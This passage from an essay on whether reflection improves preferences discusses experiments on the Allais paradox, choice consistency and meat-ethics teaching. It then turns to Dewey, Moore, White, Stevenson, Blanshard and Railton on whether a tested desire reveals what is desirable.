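Savage wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error". He agreed that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable. One can see why, since a woman who gives up a certain £20 and then draws ticket 3 may blame herself in a way she would not after losing a long shot.

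Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence about other people. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Few of those who had broken the principle switched to following it. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most followed the principle in the Allais problem.

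More recently, 147 volunteers in Germany made similar choices for real money, and 60 of them broke the principle. After reading an argument for the principle, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it after reading the argument for Allais's side, so the number breaking it went from 60 to 61.

The arguments did change how people broke the principle. At first, about as many people took the risk and then played safe as did the reverse. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 chose the pattern Allais had defended. This could mean that reflection leads people to drop inconsistencies they can't justify and keep those they can, although nobody had given them an argument for the other pattern.

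### Changing the choice or the principle

People who read an experimenter's argument may agree with it to please the experimenter. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to reduce this pressure by first asking people which principles they accepted and then having them choose gambles, so that any conflict would be between two of their own decisions.

The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw 18 rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles and decided, for each one, whether to have the rule determine a choice or to choose for themselves. Six rules were standard principles of rational choice, six were the opposites of those principles, and six were meaningless. People accepted the standard principles about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. They then chose between gambles on which earlier participants had often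 broken the principles. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither.

In one such conflict, a person prefers a 20% chance of $10 when the alternatives are a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 gamble is removed, she switches to the 40% chance of $6. But the $7 gamble was a worse version of the $10 one, so removing it seems to give her no reason to switch. The table shows how people dealt with this kind of conflict ("irrelevant alternatives") and some others. Independence is the general principle behind the lottery tickets. The figures are percentages of conflicts, not of people.

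| | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 19 | 2 | 78 | 2 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| All six opposites | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

In the laboratory, people gave up their choices much more readily than the standard principles, and they treated the opposites of those principles differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes, meaning that people would not stand by them once they understood the principle and what they had chosen.

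Accepting a principle did not help people follow it. People who had accepted a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving a conflict alone also does not show that someone has thought about it and rejected consistency. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 65% at their last, so many of them were probably tired.

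The online results, from 500 people, are harder to reconcile with the idea that revised choices show what people really want. People who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their gambles to fit it as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Some may have been willing to fit their choices to any rule they had ticked, or may not have understood the rules well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online participants a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the principle in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. These are only correlations, but they don't support the idea that more reflective people are more likely to side with the principle.

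According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break such principles by mistake or on purpose. Some ask people to endorse a principle in the abstract, while others confront them with their own choices. This difference may partly explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the principles than the German experiment did. It is easy to agree to a rule before seeing what it would make you give up. This fits Dewey's view that the man buying a suit could not know how much style mattered to him until he saw actual suits.

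### Going back a few weeks later

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know what financial advisers should assume about people's attitudes to risk. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement, with each gamble determining how much they would have to live on every year from the age of 65. The students saw the same investments in seven different formats, and later saw pairs of their own choices and could revise them. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

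At the start of the first session, the students who took part in both sessions were inconsistent between formats in 22.4% of the cases where they could have been. By the end of the second session, this had fallen to 8.4%. Circular preferences, like those of the stamp collector who kept paying to swap, also fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

About half the pairs that the students reconsidered were already consistent. The students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so being asked to think again was not enough to make them change. However, the screen showed when two choices conflicted, so a student who wanted to please the experimenters could tell what to fix. Only about 1% of the students' explanations for revising cited trying to choose as the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit such a motive.

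The improvement in consistency partly lasted. The median student began with six inconsistencies and ended the first session with two. By the start of the second session the students had slipped back somewhat, but they were still more consistent than at first. This was true even of those who now faced different sums of money, so they had probably learned to be more careful rather than memorised their answers.

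The students' choices before reflection matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their choices after reflection matched 72.2%. If they had only been tidying up their answers at random, reflection should not have brought the two sessions closer together. But the increase is small, and even among students who faced the same sums both times, more than a fifth of the choices they had reflected on were different a few weeks later.

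Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of the random part of the students' choices fell by about 70%, but they found no systematic change in how much risk the students were willing to bear on average. This seems to support Hume, because reflection appears to have removed mistakes without changing the basic preference. But when asked why they had revised a choice, the students said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The average could also have stayed the same while some students became more cautious and others more daring.

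Reflection did not reduce one kind of inconsistency. Some students would invest differently at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe income or had reached the same position without having had that choice. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. As in Allais's gambles, these students may have cared about what they could have had. Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory of this kind, which predicted that turning down a safe income would make people bolder, but found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

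### More consistent, but better?

Like the stamp collector, people who break the sure-thing principle can become consistent in more than one way. Suppose two of them think again about the lottery example, and one decides to play safe both times while the other takes the risk both times. An experimenter would record both as successes, even if the first person would have enjoyed the risk and the second badly needed £20. In that case, each would have become consistent by changing the wrong choice.

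To find out whether reflection had improved participants' preferences, a researcher would need some standard other than the principles. She could ask people years later whether they were glad they had revised their choices. The Cornell students were 21 on average, so for their retirement plans this would take about 50 years, and luck with their investments would affect their answers. Shorter experiments with everyday decisions would be easier, but the researcher would still have to decide whether to trust the judgement of someone whose preferences had changed.

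Consistency still has some value. The students whose preferences were circular had no settled view about which investment they wanted, and ranking the options gave them one. But these experiments measured little besides consistency, and they left out consequences for anyone except the person choosing.

### Teaching students about meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

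Students can agree with a statement like this without changing what they eat, so the philosophers also looked at what they bought on campus. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among the students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Scientific American reports that the data came from anonymised meal-card records and that the students did not know anyone was studying their purchases. They were therefore probably not buying less meat to please the researchers, although some may have wanted to impress classmates they ate with.

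The change in opinion and the change in purchases could fit together quite neatly. Suppose the class persuaded an extra 14% of students that factory-farmed meat is wrong, and that these students had bought meat as often as everyone else. If they all stopped buying it, the share of purchases with meat would fall by:

0.14 × 52 ≈ 7 percentage points

Schwitzgebel and colleagues found this drop, but it would also appear if every student bought slightly less meat, or if some of those who were persuaded kept buying as much meat as before while others cut back without changing their opinion. We can't tell from the totals which happened. The totals also leave out what the students ate elsewhere, and a student who chooses the bean burrito may still want the beef one.

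Daily Nous reports in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* no sign that meat purchases went back up during the two months of monitoring. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same philosophers had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by James Rachels. Half the students also watched a campaign video with footage of factory farms. Students again bought less meat afterward.

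Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the first class changed the students' minds. A student might stop buying chicken because she followed an argument about suffering, or because she remembers an image from a video at the counter. Dewey would not have dismissed the image, since he thought people deliberate by reacting to scenes they imagine. But revulsion can come from things that have no bearing on whether the food is worth eating, as with the man who learned how his cheese was ripened.

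The philosophers also picked a favourable topic. According to Scientific American, they chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it vary and are unstable. A 50-minute discussion might do much less to change a desire people have held firmly for years, such as the desire to own a house.

### Three years in the cafeteria

Economists have followed students for longer. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) report on a randomized trial in which some students heard a 50-minute talk about the damage that meat production does to the climate, while a control group heard a talk on an unrelated subject. They then tracked more than 100,000 meal choices. Students who heard the climate talk reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points and showed no sign of returning to their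 old diet over the three years.

This is the best evidence here that learning about consequences can change behaviour for a long time. An earlier analysis had left some doubt because the effect lasted through the academic year but was strongest in the first semester, according to the Vegan Society's *Research briefing*. The setting also helped. The college always offered plant-based meals at the same price as those with meat, according to Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time*, so students could act on what they had learned without paying more or learning to cook.

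The talk also covered the health risks of eating meat, so some students may have been thinking of their own health rather than the climate. Their choices don't closely match the climate argument either. They ate 11% less beef, but also 9% less poultry and 9% less fish, even though beef generally does far more damage to the climate than chicken. Perhaps they took away a simple rule about eating less meat and applied it to beef, poultry and fish alike. Dewey would approve of reflection producing a new habit, but a habit can outlast the reasons for it. If the students got used to the vegetable dishes, the change could have lasted for three years without their thinking about the climate again.

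Other evidence about climate teaching comes from what people say. In a randomised trial with 1,845 students at French universities, those who took a three-hour climate workshop expressed 7 percentage points more support for costly policies, including a tax on beef and a meat-free canteen. Students may support a beef tax more readily in a survey because their answers don't make them pay it. But a student might sincerely want the tax and still buy beef until it comes in, because her own lunch makes almost no difference to the climate. Her purchases would then understate how much her preferences had changed.

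None of these students heard an equally good case for eating meat. When the German volunteers read arguments about gambles, the case for the sure-thing principle persuaded just over half of them, and the case against it persuaded more than a third. A persuasive talk by a livestock farmer might likewise have increased meat purchases. If students heard both sides and still ate less meat, it would be more plausible that they were responding to the effects of meat production and not just going along with whichever speaker they heard.

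## Is a tested desire a discovery about what is desirable?

Suppose a student who heard the climate talk also hears a good case from a livestock farmer, thinks about both for three years, and still doesn't want beef. She might say she has found out that beef isn't worth wanting, or only that she has stopped wanting it. A researcher looking at her lunches and survey answers would see the same thing either way.

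Dewey would have encouraged her to say that she had found something out. In *The Construction of Good* (1929), he argues that desiring a thing raises the question of whether it is desirable but doesn't settle it. Only a child, he says, tries to settle it by repeating "I want it". He draws the same distinction between "admired" and "admirable" and between "blamed" and "blameworthy".

Dewey's clearest example is the difference between "eaten" and "edible". Anyone who saw a man eat a mushroom can report that he ate it. To say that the mushroom is edible, a person needs to know enough about its effects on the body to predict what will happen to the next man who eats one. Dewey thinks that calling something "desirable", like calling it "satisfactory", is also partly a prediction.

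But he thinks a judgement about what to desire is more than a forecast. He calls it "a claim on future action" and says it has a *de jure* quality, meaning that it carries some authority, whereas a liking is merely *de facto*, a matter of fact. Nothing follows from a man's liking for cigars about what he should do tomorrow, but if he judges that cigars are satisfactory, he is taking the view that he should go on getting them.

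It is fairly easy to see how experience could confirm the forecast, but harder to see how it could confirm the authority, and most of Dewey's critics have attacked him on this point.

### From "visible" to "desirable"

Mill had already notoriously tried to derive what is desirable from what people desire. In *Utilitarianism*, he says that the only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it, and likewise that the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. Since everyone desires their own happiness, he concludes that happiness is desirable.

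The English philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Mill's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" doesn't mean "able to be desired", since people can desire a neighbour's death. Mill's defenders point out that he was talking about evidence, not giving a definition, and that it is hard to think of any other evidence he could have used. Dewey does not need this defence, because he agrees with Moore that a desire on its own proves nothing. He relies on desires that have survived an inquiry.

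Moore had another argument, now called the open question argument, which does threaten Dewey. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what people desire after considering the consequences". A person can know that something fits this definition and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the definition gave the meaning of the word, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore applied this test to the suggestion that the good is what we desire to desire, and thought the question also remained open. He concluded that goodness is a simple quality which no natural science studies. He was not against a science of ethics, however. According to *Dewey and Moore on the Science of Ethics*, he shared his professor Henry Sidgwick's view that moralists had held back such a science by wanting to edify people.

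The usual reply to Moore is that an open question shows only that the answer isn't obvious from the words. People could once sensibly ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. This reply is good but incomplete. Chemists could show that the compound explained how water behaves, and a naturalist about value would need to show something similar.

### Does being "really red" oblige anyone?

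The American philosopher Morton White raised a different problem in 1949, in an article on Dewey and another pragmatist, C. I. Lewis. Imagine a tomato under a green lamp. It looks almost black, but people still say that it is really red, because it looks red to anyone with normal sight in daylight. White thought that Dewey's account gave "desirable" the same structure:

- A thing is really red if it looks red to normal people under normal conditions.
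- A thing is desirable if normal people desire it under suitable conditions, such as knowing its causes and consequences.

People can investigate the tomato's real colour and get it wrong, but nobody has a duty to do anything about it. White could not see how replacing "looks red" with "desire" would turn a statement of fact into an obligation. Dewey's own example has the same difficulty, because a mushroom can be edible without anyone being obliged to eat it.

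Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, argues that White objected to Dewey's attempt to define moral judgements in empirical terms because the definition lost what makes them obligations. Readers have often taken White to be making the less specific charge that Dewey derived an "ought" from an "is". White gave Lewis more credit for separating moral judgements from empirical ones. Sánchez García (2017), in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory*, explains that Lewis held that judgements of value are always empirical, but that empirical facts alone can never determine what is right and just. White thought this left Lewis with a different problem, because Lewis recognised only two kinds of knowledge, empirical knowledge and knowledge of what is true by definition. If moral statements aren't empirical, they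 must either be true by definition or not be knowledge at all. Sánchez García replies that Lewis never thought moral statements were free of empirical content.

Dewey's former student Sidney Hook, who accepted the nickname "Dewey's bulldog", took his side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sidney Hook*, he argued that naturalism could give moral decisions an objective basis, because people can judge a policy by how well it resolves the problem it addresses. The best defence of Dewey along these lines is that people ask whether something is desirable when they have a decision to make, whereas they seldom have to decide anything about the colour of a tomato.

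An example from Jennifer Welchman's chapter *Dewey's moral philosophy* (2010) shows how this would work. A captain sees a storm ahead and has to choose a port. One port is very safe but would delay the voyage and cost him money, another is less safe but quicker, and his home port would cost him money but let the crew see their families. If he concludes that the quicker port is best, he doesn't need a further reason to steer for it, because he was already looking for a port. Welchman says whatever made him deliberate also explains why he acts on the answer.

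Dewey wrote a reply to White that was published only after Dewey's death. Sinclair takes it to suggest that White was right about one thing, that Dewey understood the connection between science and morals in normative terms. On this view, "really red" already has some normative force, because someone who says that the tomato is really red is telling other people to go by how it looks in daylight and ignore how it looks under the lamp. Dewey had said much the same in 1929, when he pointed out that scientists constantly judge that some facts are worth treating as evidence or that an experiment is advisable. White answered in *Desire and Desirability* (1996), 44 years after Dewey's death.

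Dewey's reply narrows the gap between science and morals, but it doesn't provide the kind of obligation White had in mind. The reason a woman buying paint has to look at it in daylight doesn't apply to a man with no interest in paint, and advice about safe ports is no use to a captain who hopes to wreck his ship for the insurance. Sinclair thinks White was wrong to expect a theory of obligation from Dewey, because Dewey's practical judgements are fallible directives for dealing with problems. This makes Dewey easier to defend, but it leaves him without an account of obligations that most people accept, such as a landlord's obligation to repair his tenants' roof even if the leak has never given him any trouble.

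Some moral realists also accept that a fact about value need not give everyone a reason to act. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him, and imagines him agreeing that his attitude is unjust but adding, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice perfectly well and uses the idea to predict what other people will do, but he doesn't care about it. If Railton is right, White's objection leaves it possible to discover what is desirable, and implies only that some people could make the discovery without caring about it.

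### Agreeing about everything except what to do

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who dispute the cause of a fever disagree in belief. Two friends planning dinner disagree in attitude if one wants music and the other wants quiet, even if they agree on the facts about every restaurant in town.

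Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. People often want different things because they expect different consequences, and then evidence can bring them together. But he saw no guarantee that it would. If a cautious walker and a reckless one agree on every fact about a log and still disagree about whether to cross it, neither has another fact to point out. Stevenson concluded that words like "good" have not only a descriptive meaning but also an emotive one, which expresses the speaker's attitude and invites other people to share it.

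Dewey answered him in "Ethical Subject-Matter and Language" (1945). He agreed that people use moral language to influence one another, but denied that this gives it a special kind of meaning. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that smoking has damaged his lungs may be trying to make him stop, but she is still stating a fact. Dewey thought that people's likes and dislikes are part of what moral judgements are about. He also thought that the more a speaker relies on loaded words and tone of voice instead of reasons, the less the result is a moral judgement.

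This is a reasonable objection to Stevenson's theory of meaning, but it doesn't apply to the two walkers. They aren't using loaded words, and they have already given each other all their reasons.

Welchman reports Dewey's more general argument that if our passions simply gave us our values, nobody could really disagree about values, criticise them or doubt their own, yet people do all three. Stevenson can explain the disagreement, since the two friends have to sort something out before they can eat. He has more trouble explaining doubt, because the accountant who wondered whether to become a teacher seemed to be asking what her attitude ought to be, not what it was.

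A. J. Ayer, who like Stevenson thought that moral statements express feelings, had written that people can argue about morals only if they take some system of values for granted. Railton replies that the same is true of science. No amount of evidence will force a man to accept a theory if he doesn't care about getting the world right, or if he cares more about keeping his religion. Science and morals still differ, because someone who ignores the evidence about ice will eventually fall through it, whatever he values, while the reckless walker may break his leg and still say that the lake was worth it.

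### The dog on the bedspread

Stevenson thought Dewey had made value too much like a fact, while Blanshard, in *Instrumentalism*, thought Dewey had made it depend too much on people.

In Blanshard's example, a man named Jones finds that his dog has muddied his bedspread and torn a hole in it. Jones is fond of the dog, but he loses his temper and beats it mercilessly, wanting to hurt it. If things become good because someone desires them, Blanshard says, then Jones has made the dog's pain good by wanting it. Blanshard thinks it is more humane, but still untrue, to say that the pain is bad because people in general dislike such things. He holds that misery would be bad even if the only creature in the universe that could feel anything were one miserable dog, crayfish or earthworm, too simple to have desires.

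Dewey can answer the case of Jones fairly easily, because he never said that whatever a person wants in a temper is desirable. Jones would probably regret the beating the next morning, and even if he didn't, Dewey would ask him to consider what it did to the dog and what it was doing to his character. The lonely earthworm is a much harder case, because nobody is there to appraise its pain and the pain has no further consequences.

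Dewey's defender could say that the earthworm's pain is bad for the earthworm because the animal is struggling to get away from it. This would keep value tied to something like desire, though the desire would be the animal's own. Blanshard tries to block this reply by supposing the creature is too simple to have desires, but then it is less clear that it is suffering. Some patients given morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, and few people would feel very sorry for them because of it. If the earthworm doesn't mind its pain at all, Blanshard's verdict loses much of its appeal.

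Stevenson's followers have a neater answer. A person who thinks about the earthworm now can disapprove of its suffering, including its suffering in universes where she does not exist. So she can say the pain would be bad even if nobody disapproved of it. Blanshard would not have accepted this, because he thought the pain was bad before anyone took an attitude to it.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

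Railton tries to place value among natural facts without making it depend on what people happen to think. He mentions Dewey as a naturalist who offered a basis for moral criticism but lost a firm connection with psychology. His own account starts with the example of a traveller called Lonnie.

In an example of Railton's, Lonnie is abroad, homesick and feeling ill, and he wants a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it will upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help him, but he doesn't want any. Railton defines a person's good, roughly, as what that person would want himself to seek if he knew all the facts, so he counts the clear fluids, rather than the milk, as good for Lonnie.

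The fluids are good because of ordinary facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes, and the drinks he can get, not because of the imaginary well-informed Lonnie. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, a fully informed physicist will estimate the chance at one in five, but her estimate doesn't make the chance what it is.

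Railton then argues that these facts help explain how people fare. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless because, on Railton's account, Tad's wants fitted his interests better, or as people say, he knew what was good for him. Tad's *belief* that his wants fitted his interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could believe this just as firmly about his desire for milk and still feel worse.

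The facts about Lonnie's interests can also change what he wants. He drinks the milk and feels terrible. Then he passes a shop with a sign for 7-Up, which also reminds him of home, and drinks two bottles. He feels better within hours, buys more, and feels much better the next morning. On later trips, he looks for 7-Up or something like it whenever he feels this way. Eventually he comes to want clear fluids when he is ill abroad, and no longer wants milk.

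Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. People try things and tend to keep the wants that turn out well. His evidence is mostly a general argument from evolution. Humans act on wants more than on instincts, so they would not have lasted long if their wants had not adjusted at all to their needs. He admits the argument has a "breezy plausibility", like the argument that human eyes must be able to see things the size of our predators. The experiments on rats that learned the value of a drink by tasting it fit the mechanism quite well.

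The mechanism extends beyond bodily needs. In another of Railton's examples, an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out for mathematics takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better. But the mechanism is less reliable when people feel the effects of going wrong less directly. Railton thinks many people live out a normal life without ever noticing some of their most basic interests. Culture helps people learn from the experience of earlier generations, but it can also lead them to want things that are bad for them.

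Lonnie learns with much less thought than Dewey recommends. He never works out that he was dehydrated, and he may believe the lime flavour cured him. If so, he will look for lime sorbet on his next trip. The woman who gave up ordinary ice cream knew lactose was the trouble, so she could tell which other foods to avoid. Feedback can improve a desire without any reflection, but people who understand the feedback can use it in new situations.

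Feedback can also favour the wrong desire. Railton notes that people consume more and more sugar even in societies that know it is a health hazard. Sugar tastes good at once and does its damage years later, so a person who relies on this feedback will learn to want it. He thinks the human body evolved in conditions so different from ours that we should expect some such mismatches.

### Three marks of a discovery

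Railton says that a realist about anything has to show two things: that it is the way it is whatever people think about it, and that people can interact with it in a way that affects what they think. These conditions suggest how to tell a discovery about value from a mere change of mind. A discovery should have three marks:

- **Fallibility:** the person could have been wrong beforehand.
- **Independence:** the answer doesn't depend on anyone's judging it to be so.
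- **Convergence:** people who look into the matter separately tend to reach the same answer.

Lonnie's need for fluids has all three features. He thought milk would help, and he was wrong. Water would relieve his dehydration even if he thought it was poison. Doctors in Lima and Oslo would give him the same advice without consulting each other.

A follower of Hume will say, as in the ice cream case, that this is only a discovery about means. To show that Lonnie discovered something about ends, we would need to show that feeling well is worth wanting, and the marks are less help with that. It is hard to imagine being wrong about it. Nearly everyone agrees, but they may agree only because evolution gave them all the same dislike of feeling ill, in which case their judgments are not independent. Railton can reply that no further fact is missing, because on his view being good for Lonnie just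 is suiting a creature made like Lonnie, though anyone who found Moore's question open will find it open here too.

An acquired taste gives a more mixed result. Suppose a man of thirty hates olives, but his wife's parents serve them every Sunday, and by thirty-five he loves them. If he once said that he would never like them, he was wrong, though he was right that they tasted horrible to him at thirty. He has discovered that he was capable of liking them.

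His liking is also partly his own doing, since he kept eating olives to be polite. This need not count against independence. Railton points out that a man's weight and income depend on his past choices but are still objective facts about him. Similarly, the man now enjoys olives whether or not anyone judges that he does. By contrast, if he enjoyed a wine only while he believed it was expensive, his opinion would be producing the pleasure.

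People don't all come to like olives, and the man's sister still can't bear them. But the value Railton describes is always value *for* someone, so the two can agree that olives are good to serve him and bad to serve her, and a stranger who watched them eat would agree too. The man has made a real discovery about how well olives suit him. It doesn't show that his sister is missing anything, and he might still have done better to spend those Sundays learning to like oysters.

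When ideals conflict, there may be much less to discover. Blanshard mentions the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who wanted both to devote himself entirely to his studies and to marry Regine Olsen. He broke off the engagement while he still loved her and never stopped being torn about it.

Kierkegaard's decision depended partly on facts. He could have been wrong about whether marriage would stop him from writing, and a married writer could have told him so. But suppose he had known for certain that marriage would make him happier and halve the number of books he wrote. He would still have had to decide how much the unwritten books mattered. If he got that wrong, it is not clear what would have revealed the mistake. Had he married, he might have come to see those books as a small loss, much as the parents Paul describes come to prefer being parents. A pastor and a publisher who knew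 everything about him might well have given him opposite advice.

Dewey's own test doesn't settle the matter either. He often says that a desire has proved itself if acting on it resolves the conflict the person began with. Blanshard objects that people can resolve conflicts in bad ways. A man torn between staying in bed and doing his duty can end the conflict by going back to sleep. Dewey could answer that the man has only postponed the conflict, because he will still have the duty when he wakes. But if Kierkegaard had stopped loving Regine or stopped caring about philosophy, his conflict would have ended, and his peace of mind would not have shown that he had made the right choice.

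Disagreement doesn't always mean that there is nothing to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hook says he was more cautious than Dewey about calling political inquiry scientific, because natural scientists reach agreement while political disagreements last. In defence of using a single method for both, it adds that Galileo could not persuade critics who refused to look through his telescope. Some moral disagreements also persist because people refuse to look at the evidence, and the planters' disagreement with the abolitionists was probably one of them. The planters also agreed with one another, which shows that agreement is weak evidence when it comes from people with the same interest in the answer. But Kierkegaard's two advisers have looked at everything there is to see, and neither has anything to gain if the other is wrong.

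### Realists, expressivists and constructivists

Philosophers who accept all of these results can still describe them differently. A realist like Railton will say that the fluids were good for Lonnie before anyone knew it, so Lonnie made a discovery in the full sense. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, calls his view less realist than some rival views because it explains value through people's interests and feelings and doesn't treat value as a separate part of the world. A stronger realist, such as Blanshard, would say that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants.

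Expressivists, who follow Ayer and Stevenson, hold that calling something desirable expresses an attitude towards it. They will say that Lonnie discovered what clear fluids do and, because he wants to be well, now favours them. They can also let the student say that she was *wrong* to want beef, since she would be expressing disapproval of her old desire. Simon Blackburn has argued that expressivists are entitled to talk in this way about mistakes and even about truth. They don't need to say that facts about value caused her to change.

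Railton thinks that such facts do explain changes in desire. An expressivist can object that "water relieves dehydration" fully explains Tad's recovery without mentioning what was good for him. Railton replies that physicists can explain a chemical element's valence, its capacity to combine with others, by the structure of its atoms, but valence still exists. The comparison works if "good for him" identifies a pattern that is useful in many cases besides dehydration. Railton claims only that a theory of this kind may be possible, and says he is in no position to judge whether its predictions are correct. One prediction is that people will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. This fits the difference between Lonnie and Kierkegaard, though expressivists would expect the same.

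Constructivists hold that a judgement of value is true if it follows, given the facts, from the point of view of someone who already values things. The student may care about the climate and animals, and find that her desire for beef doesn't fit with her other values. On this account she discovers what her own values commit her to, and she can be wrong about that, as people can be wrong about a long sum. If Kierkegaard's values didn't settle how much a book was worth compared with a marriage, a constructivist can say that there was no answer until he gave one. The view's weakness is that a man whose values all support his cruelty seems to have nothing to discover.

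### Constructed, but open to test

Dewey does not fit neatly into any of these groups. According to Welchman, he held that value judgements can be true or false in a practical sense, which separates him from the expressivists, but that there are no specifically moral facts for them to describe, which separates him from most realists.

Dewey's title, *The Construction of Good*, suggests constructivism. He calls unexamined enjoyments "problematic goods", and compares turning them into values to the way people got heat and light beyond what nature supplies. They studied the conditions that produce warmth, rather than just praising it, and then made fires and furnaces.

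Dewey calls value constructed, but he does not mean that people can make it up as they like. An architect constructs a house, and the house can still fall down. Dewey says that comparing her plans with the idea of a perfect house would not help her. She has to know about the ground, the materials and the people who will live there. He treats moral rules the same way, as hypotheses that people should keep or change according to what happens when they act on them, and he writes that a moral law is "not something to swear by and stick to at all hazards".

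Dewey and Railton would therefore expect the same things to happen to Lonnie, but they might describe an undiscovered good differently. Suppose Lonnie flies home early without trying the clear fluids. Railton would say the fluids were good for him all along. Dewey would probably say they could have become a value if Lonnie had found out what they did and drunk them knowingly. Railton's description is more natural for a dehydrated traveller, because Lonnie missed something that would have helped him and was unlucky never to find out about it.

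Dewey's description seems to fit Kierkegaard better. The worth of the life he chose depended partly on what he then did with it, including writing books he had not yet thought of, so it is hard to believe that the right answer already existed when he broke off his engagement. But while an architect can ask a surveyor who did not build her house to check whether it is sound, Kierkegaard had to judge his life as the person it had made him.

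## What would a person want if fully informed?

Nobody could tell Kierkegaard how both of his possible lives would have turned out, but some philosophers think his good depends on what he would have wanted if he had known. They imagine a man just like Kierkegaard, except that he knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning, and they define what is good for Kierkegaard by what this man would want. Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics*, in which a man's good is what he would now want if he foresaw and could fully imagine all the consequences of every course open to him.

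Loeb (1995) calls full-information theories of this kind "enormously popular". They appeal to people partly because they might answer White, who could not see how a fact could have any authority over what people do. If the fact is about what a person would herself want, she is at least likely to care about it.

Michael Smith puts the problem more generally in his part of a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He lists three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, people who make them normally have some motive to act on them, and motives require desires. Since beliefs and desires are separate states, it is hard to see how a belief could bring a motive with it. A theory that defines value by what people would favour under suitable conditions may be able to keep all three claims, because a moral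 judgement then expresses a belief about the person's own possible desires.

### Four definitions

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to replace the word "good" with a term that people could apply using only facts and logic. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed "rationally desired". Sennett quotes his definition in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*: a desire is rational if it "would survive or be produced by careful cognitive psychotherapy for that person", and irrational if it would not survive. Cognitive psychotherapy in Brandt's sense, which doesn't require a therapist, means confronting a desire with relevant information by repeatedly calling it to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.

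Railton, who acknowledges a debt to Brandt, starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and makes no mistakes in working out means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The facts about A that would lead A+ to his answer give A an objective interest. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

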